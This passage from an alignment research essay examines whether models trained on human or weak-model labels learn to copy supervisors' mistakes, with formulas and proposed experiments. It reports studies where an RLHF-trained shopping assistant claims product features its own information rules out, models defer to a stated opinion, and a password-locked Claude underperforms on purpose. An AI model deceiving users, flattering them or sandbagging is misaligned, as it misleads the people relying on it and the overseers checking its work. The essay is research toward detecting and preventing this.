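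The story experiment therefore shows a model learning to sound right when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't check the one it gives. It is poor evidence that human feedback makes models withhold answers they know.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, separate the two possibilities much better. Their AI assistant helped people shop. It had private information about the products, while the customer could see only the prices. For the cheapest item, the researchers varied what the assistant's information included about a feature the customer wanted, then recorded whether it claimed the item had that feature. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction:

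| The feature, according to the assistant's information | Claimed the item had it, before RLHF | Claimed the item had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Ignorance about the product can't explain the bottom row, since the model had been given the information. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used its answer probabilities to estimate what it believed. Those beliefs stayed fairly accurate after RLHF, but the model's claims to customers depended on them much less than before.

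This is good evidence that training for approval can lead a model to make claims that contradict the information it has. However, the models were small, and rewarding immediate satisfaction made the problem more likely, because a customer can be pleased with a purchase before finding out that it lacks the feature. The behaviour also isn't human simulation in the strict sense, since a customer who can see only prices has no view about the feature for the model to predict.

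### A character's opinion in place of the truth

Methods for finding the truth without labels can find a person's opinion instead. In one test of contrast-consistent search, Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt. The resulting probes tended to track Alice's opinion rather than the correct answer.

In the school maths problems that Canavan and colleagues used, the character was a professor. Mentioning the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. Some of the methods prompted the model directly, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

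The model could solve the same problems without the added sentence about a professor, so a lack of ability didn't cause its mistakes. A person's stated opinion can therefore be more salient to a model than an answer it can work out.

Probes on the false-belief stories recover the truth more easily than the character's mistake, but those stories state the truth outright. In the maths problems, the prompt states the professor's answer, and the model has to calculate the correct one. A person supervising a superhuman model would rely on knowledge that the model has to work out for itself, so the maths problems are probably the better guide to that case.

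Neither experiment trained a model on human labels. Both put the person's opinion in the prompt, so the model didn't have to predict it. Canavan and colleagues used a base model and didn't test weak-to-strong training, but they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on mistaken human supervision left models worse than their base versions.

### Models trained to err on cue

In several experiments, researchers have trained a model to make another party's mistakes and then checked whether it still represents the correct answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise, such as when it contained "Alice". The researchers then trained linear probes on the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts.

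The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than the ones the probe had trained on. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random true answer above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models' activations still contained the right answers when the models gave Bob's wrong ones.

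This experiment cleanly separates what a model knows from what it outputs, and the result is encouraging because learning to copy someone's mistakes didn't erase the truth. But training also required these models to answer correctly for Alice, so they had to keep the truth available. A model trained only on human labels is never required to answer correctly where those labels are wrong.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied a similar case in a much more capable model. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 on maths problems to imitate the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt contained a password, and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 otherwise. Without the password, then, the model was trained to be a supervisor simulator, with another AI as the supervisor.

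The locked model seems to have been able to detect many of its own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements, its answers separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message, the imagined user claimed there was a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. The best combination of honesty training and prompting, which used no labels for the maths problems, recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance.

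In one of the study's four other settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is neutral, but wrongly when it implies that the user means harm. Across all five settings, training on examples of honest answers to unrelated questions raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt raised it to 65%. The models could also often identify their own false statements, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that models don't easily learn to maintain a lie across different contexts.

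Asking a human simulator to check its own work could be a less effective way to catch it. The password training covered solving maths problems and largely didn't change how the model judged finished solutions. But companies also collect human judgments about whether answers are correct. If a model learned to reproduce those judgments too, it would approve the mistakes that people miss.

A 2026 experiment tested whether training on false answers makes a model dishonest in other areas. Researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B read blog posts and argue for each blogger's gender, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on its wrong answers and another on its right ones. On unrelated questions about topics the Chinese government censors, the two copies changed in nearly the same way.

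The researchers then kept 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender. In 74% of these cases, a linear probe could find the right gender in the model's activations before the model began to reason. Training on these arguments made the model somewhat more likely to adopt the government's framing on the censorship questions, but did not affect its results on a test of lying under pressure.

These results suggest that training a model on answers it has the information to reject mostly teaches it those answers rather than a general tendency to lie. However, the last test used very few examples, and a human simulator would do enough harm without that tendency if it gave the answers people would give to the kinds of questions they labelled.

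### Outperforming the people in the data

Models often outperform the people whose decisions they learned from, which looks like strong evidence against the worry that they learn human mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only on the moves of players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of about 1500.

The explanation is that the players' mistakes were varied. A language model produces a probability for each possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely one:

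$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's original probability for move $i$, $q_i$ is the probability after the adjustment, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position. In one case, the other 60% spread evenly over four different blunders. In the other, they all make the same blunder. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will play the right move this often:

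| Temperature | Four different blunders | One shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |

Sampling at a low temperature, like taking a majority vote among labellers, removes scattered mistakes but reinforces shared ones. The model trained on games by chess players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

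The chess model only predicts what people would play, yet it plays better than most of them. So a model that is more accurate than its human labellers may be a truthful model reporting its own knowledge, or a human simulator predicting the majority answer, which avoids individual people's slips. The two give different answers only on questions that most people get wrong.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* comes closer to a direct test with human labels. The task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote, and pretrained models are far better at it than people are. According to the paper, a method that uses no human labels brought out this ability considerably better than training on human labels. But we can't tell from lower accuracy alone whether the models trained on human labels copied misjudgments that people share or just learned less because the labels were noisy.

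### Christiano's expectation

In 2021, Christiano expected that models would eventually give the answers people would approve of instead of honest ones, but that systems like GPT-3 would not have this problem. The evidence so far is compatible with both predictions. GPT-3 repeated popular myths, but it had learned them from its pretraining text before anyone trained it on human judgments. The problem Christiano had in mind requires training that rewards human approval.

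The shopping assistant fits Christiano's expectation that simple forms of the problem would appear well before planned deception. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to claim product features that its own information ruled out, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was pursuing a plan. Cases where a model had the right answer but gave a sycophantic one also fit. Christiano was right about the broad version of his prediction, in which a model gives whatever answer scores well.

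There is much less evidence for the narrower prediction. None of these experiments shows a model that learned from human labels, could have answered a new question correctly, and instead gave the labellers' mistaken answer because it was predicting what they would say. The password-locked model comes close, but its supervisor was an AI and its developers trained it to imitate. The models trained on human judgments of blog posts performed below their ability, but the reasons are unclear.

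This is weak evidence that such models don't exist, because few of the experiments could have found one. Most used no human labels, put the person's opinion in the prompt, or measured approval where the person had no answer to copy. Because GPT-3 was limited, Christiano had reason not to expect any such models from that generation. That reason no longer applies to models that can outperform the people who label their training data.

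## How far weak-model experiments overstate generalization, and how to test it

How much experiments with small supervisors overstate what human supervision will achieve depends partly on how much PGR falls with each extra mistake a student copies, which is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions.

### What a copied mistake costs

Suppose the student gives the right answer wherever its supervisor does. On the other questions the supervisor is wrong, so the student is right whenever it disagrees. If $a$ is the supervisor's accuracy and $q$ is the error agreement, then:

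$$\text{student accuracy}=a+(1-a)(1-q)$$

With $c$ for the accuracy of the strong ceiling, this gives:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{c-a}$$

For a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and a ceiling of 90%, the results are:

| Error agreement ($q$) | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90% | 1 |
| 60% | 82% | 0.6 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 70% | 0 |

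If error agreement $q$ is 60% with a small network and 90% with a person, the student loses three quarters of its gain. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured $q$ for a human overseer of a superhuman model.

In this example, even a student that matches the ceiling shares a third of its supervisor's mistakes. The ceiling gets 10 of every 100 questions wrong, and if it too is right wherever the supervisor is, those 10 are among the supervisor's 30 mistakes. The other 20 are avoidable, because the strong model answers those questions correctly after training on correct labels. At an error agreement of 60%, the student copies 18 of the 30 mistakes. If those 18 include the 10 that the ceiling also makes, the student has copied 8 of the 20 avoidable mistakes, or 40%. PGR is one minus that share. Goel and colleagues found that their students copied about 28% of avoidable mistakes,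 which would mean a PGR of about 0.72 if the students had kept all their supervisors' right answers.

The student's gain, $(1-a)(1-q)$, equals the share of all questions on which it disagrees with its supervisor. This is a yes-or-no counterpart of Charikar and colleagues' result that the gain is at least as large as the student's misfit to the weak labels.

Real students get some questions wrong that their supervisor gets right. Suppose the student with an error agreement of 60% loses 5% of its supervisor's right answers. Its accuracy falls from 82% to 78.5%, and its PGR from 0.6 to about 0.43. A better imitator would probably lose fewer, because predicting the supervisor also reproduces its right answers. If the student with an error agreement of 90% loses only 1%, its PGR is about 0.12. The difference in PGR between the two students is then 0.31, compared with 0.45 in the table. The simple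 formula therefore exaggerates the harm of imitation where the supervisor knows things that the student doesn't. This correction should matter less for a model that is far ahead of people on the task.

### Two routes to an inflated score

A language model's familiarity with people could raise its score in today's experiments in two ways. First, the student model has learned to predict people but not small networks, so it may copy few of its small supervisor's mistakes, which keeps $q$ low.

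The other is that people wrote most of the benchmark questions and decided which answers were correct, so the correct answer is usually what a competent person would say. A student could ignore its supervisor, predict a competent person's answer and score very well. The test can't distinguish this student from one that reports what it takes to be true.

Suppose competent people get 90% of a benchmark right, and so does the strong ceiling. A student that predicts the people's answers has a PGR of 1. Now suppose the same people supervise a harder task, on which they are right only 70% of the time, while the ceiling is still 90%. If the student still predicts what competent people would say, its PGR is 0, because the people it predicts are now its supervisors.

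Christiano had a similar worry about his proposed experiment with French, where honest answers resemble text people have already written. The blog post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* goes further. It argues that if weak labels work by steering the student towards the closest thing in its pretraining data, the method's limit should be roughly the best performance in that data, which in many domains is the best human performance. It concedes that a network's other biases might take it past this limit.

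This problem overlaps with pretraining leakage, but removing the benchmark questions from the pretraining text wouldn't solve it, because a model can predict how a competent person would answer a question nobody has asked before.

It is unclear whether students take this route, and two of OpenAI's tasks suggest that they don't do so automatically. The chess games in the GPT-4 pretraining data all came from players rated 1800 or higher, so the models had learned to predict good players. Burns and colleagues report that after training on labels from much weaker models, some large students solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning. Those students would have done better to keep predicting good players, but training on the weak labels moved them away from doing so.

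Reward modelling is a more informative test, because its correct answers are human judgments by definition. If familiarity with people were enough to score well, students should have done best on this task, but they did poorly. Perhaps the small supervisors' labels were too inaccurate to indicate whose judgment the student should predict, or the models were less familiar with the preferences of ChatGPT's labellers than with ordinary human answers. Either way, the result counts against a simple version of the argument in which a pretrained model readily defaults to predicting people.

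Burns and colleagues also tried prompting the students with five weakly labeled examples on seven of the language tasks. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive fine-tuning. They think prompting encourages a model to predict some useful kind of human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output what it has learned, regardless of how it learned it. They also conjecture that exposure to similar questions in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If they are right, prompting should fall behind fine-tuning on tasks that people have never written about. They left this comparison to future work.

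### A student that had never seen the answers

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment in which the students could not have seen the answers during pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a network on pictures without labels, so they had never learned to classify anything.

AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into categories. The researchers froze each DINO network and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict AlexNet's labels. They then tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs with correct labels.

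| Strong model | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with a ResNet-50 network | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO with a ViT-B/8 network | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student gained more in absolute terms but recovered a smaller share of a much larger gap. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, also found that how well weak-to-strong training works depends on the capability gap.

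The result is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require pretraining leakage. DINO had learned representations of pictures that made the right categories easy to pick out, and AlexNet's flawed labels were enough to find them.

The experiment doesn't test imitation saliency, though. DINO's pretraining gave it no practice at predicting AlexNet's outputs, just as GPT-4's gave it little practice at predicting those of small networks. DINO was also trained on no human-written text, so it was even less likely than a language model to represent human mistakes. The PGRs of 41.5% and 57.8% therefore come from a student poorly prepared to imitate either a weak model or a human.

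Researchers could test the concern with a variation in which people label the photographs under a time limit and make mistakes such as confusing similar breeds of dog. They would then train probes on those labels using two image models of similar accuracy, one trained only on pictures and one also trained on captions people wrote. If the model trained on captions copied more of the human mistakes, its exposure to human language would be a likely reason.

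### Why the bias could be small, or run the other way

The near-zero PGR with the weak label in the prompt is an extreme case, and a student with a human overseer could do much better, because human mistakes may be less predictable than the argument assumes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares simulated pupils with real ones on the turns where the real pupil made an error. Most of the simulated turns did not contain the same error, although fine-tuning made the simulations more realistic overall. *ChatBench* (2025) is less reassuring. Its simulator of people answering questions with an AI system's help at first couldn't reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. After fine-tuning on conversations about 237 questions, it predicted results on 159 new questions much better, with the correlation rising by 22 to 26 points.

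The two findings are compatible. A simulated pupil has to make a particular error in the middle of a conversation, while *ChatBench* checks how accurate people are on each question. *ChatBench* is the closer comparison for yes-or-no labels, because each question has just one wrong answer, so a student only needs to know which questions people get wrong.

A human supervisor may also outperform a small network by enough to offset some extra imitation. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the small network is right 70% of the time, and a student copies 90% of the people's mistakes. That student is 82% accurate, the same as one that copies 60% of the small network's mistakes. With a ceiling of 90%, PGR is 0.2 for the student of the people and 0.6 for the student of the small network, so a lower PGR doesn't always mean a worse model.

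Human overseers can also get help from scalable oversight, a family of methods for strengthening the overseer, for example by having AI systems point out flaws in an answer. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* treats this as a separate approach to the same problem, which developers can combine with better training on weak labels. This help should raise $a$, but it may remove the scattered slips first and leave the misconceptions that the overseer and the AI assistant share. The remaining mistakes would then be fewer and more predictable.

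Developers could also discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the small supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The small supervisors' confidence was usually a reliable guide to their accuracy, but people can be very sure of a popular misconception, so discarding their less confident labels could leave the misconception in the training data.

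Another option is to have people label only what they can judge well. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the aim as teaching a model the concept of truth on questions people can answer, in the hope that it will apply the concept to questions they can't. The model then has no wrong labels to copy, but what it learns may still not carry over to the harder questions. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with difficulty rated by how human players did. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

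**Bootstrapping.** In bootstrapping, a weak supervisor trains a slightly stronger model, which then labels data for a stronger one, and so on, so people might need to supervise only the first model. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models in chess and got clearly higher PGR than by training the largest model directly. The gains were small on language tasks, and there were none in reward modelling. If people supervised only the first model, the later steps would look more like today's experiments. But if that model had learned human mistakes, it would pass them on, and they would be as familiar to each later model as if a person had made them.

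These points suggest that small models would be a fair substitute for human supervisors, with little bias, if most human mistakes were random slips, if the small model's mistakes were mostly ones it had learned from human text, or if the student trained on too few labels to learn the patterns in either supervisor's mistakes. Human labels are expensive, so a company might well collect fewer of them than an experiment can get from a small model.

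Weak-model experiments could also understate generalization. A small fine-tuned network may rely on a crude shortcut, such as answering yes to long questions, which a large student can learn from few labels. A varied group of people might make mistakes that follow no such rule. If the student repeated 80% of the network's errors but 60% of the people's, and both supervisors were 70% accurate, PGR would be 0.3 in the experiment and 0.6 with human supervision.

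### Experiments that would measure the effect

The most direct test would train a student to predict its small supervisor, so that it is as familiar with that network as language models are with people. Researchers would continue pretraining one copy of a pretrained model on many of the supervisor's answers, each marked as the supervisor's, and a second copy on the same number of answers from an unrelated small model. Both copies would then go through ordinary weak-to-strong training on new questions, with no indication of who supplied the labels.

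Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two equally capable students, the one that is better at imitating the weak labels will generalize worse. The blog post predicts that GPT-4 would likewise generalize worse under a fine-tuned GPT-2's supervision if that GPT-2's answers had made up a significant part of GPT-4's pretraining data. Researchers could test this by comparing two copies of a strong model, only one of which had practiced predicting the weak model's answers. If PGR hardly differed between the copies, the ability to imitate would matter less than argued. Each copy would need its own strong ceiling, because reading many wrong answers might also teach a model false things. The researchers could also vary the amount of practice to see how quickly any effect appears.

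**Hints of graded reliability.** Another experiment would test cases between OpenAI's ordinary tasks and the version with the weak label in the prompt. Each prompt would include a hint that matches the weak label with probability $h$. At $h=0.5$ the hint gives no information about the weak label, and at $h=1$ it is the label.

Consider an ideal student that knows the truth and is trying to predict a supervisor with accuracy $a$. When the hint contradicts the truth, the odds that the label agrees with the hint are:

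$$\frac{(1-a)\,h}{a\,(1-h)}$$

These odds favour the hint only if $h$ is greater than $a$. With a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, the student should ignore a hint that matches the label 65% of the time and follow one that matches it 75% of the time. Following the 75% hint lowers the student's accuracy to 60%, below the supervisor's, because the hint adds random errors to the supervisor's mistakes. PGR would therefore fall below zero, then rise back to zero as the hints became perfect. Error agreement would be easier to interpret, since it equals $h$ for a student that always follows the hint.

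Real students would probably change more gradually, and the experiment would show the shape of the curve. Researchers could then fine-tune a model to predict the labels of real overseers, measure how often it succeeds, and find that level of reliability on the curve. The resulting estimate would probably overstate the danger, because reading a hint takes less work than predicting a person.

Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest available models to check that the results resemble those with small networks. Adults know the correct answers, so researchers could calculate PGR. A fair comparison would use three equally accurate sets of labels for the same questions: one from the children, one from a small network, and one made by flipping correct labels at random. If students copied more avoidable mistakes from the children than from the network, that would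 directly support imitation saliency. The children's labels should come from as many sources as the network's, since combining several people's answers removes some of their mistakes.

A good result with children might only mean that the student had switched from predicting a child to predicting an adult who knows the answers. Ruling this out requires questions that competent adults also get wrong. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano sorts questions by how well people can answer them. One suitable category is questions on which careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch. Examples might include mathematical proofs with errors that reviewers missed, or code with security flaws that were found years later. The corrections would have to be absent from the model's pretraining data, or the model might remember them.

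Christiano also suggested training a model to play Go and then asking it in English whether a group of stones is alive or what its opponent is likely to do. If the model had learned the game without reading human commentary, it couldn't answer by recalling what people say about such positions.

**Measuring the simulator.** Researchers could also measure how easily a model learns to predict each kind of supervisor, without any weak-to-strong training. They would fine-tune the same pretrained model to predict the labels of people and of equally accurate small networks, then plot how well it predicts each supervisor's mistakes against the number of labels it has seen. The curves would give rough values for the simulator's error rate and its extra description length, the two unknowns in the crossover formula. *ChatBench* nearly provides one point on the human curve, but it has no matching result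 for a small network.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ran any of these experiments, though one may exist. The study of the password-locked Claude, which had learned to imitate a weaker model, didn't compare it with an equally capable student that lacked this practice.

All of these tests need correct answers to at least some questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves, for linear students and squared error, that unlabelled data can't always show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. In one example, two possible worlds have the same questions, supervisors' answers and students' answers, and differ only in which answers are correct. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the average squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Some correct labels are enough to tell the worlds apart. When the task is to choose among several supervisors,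 the number of correct labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. EleutherAI reaches a similar conclusion from its own mixed results. Developers who train a superhuman model on human labels would need to check its generalization against something more reliable than ordinary human judgment.
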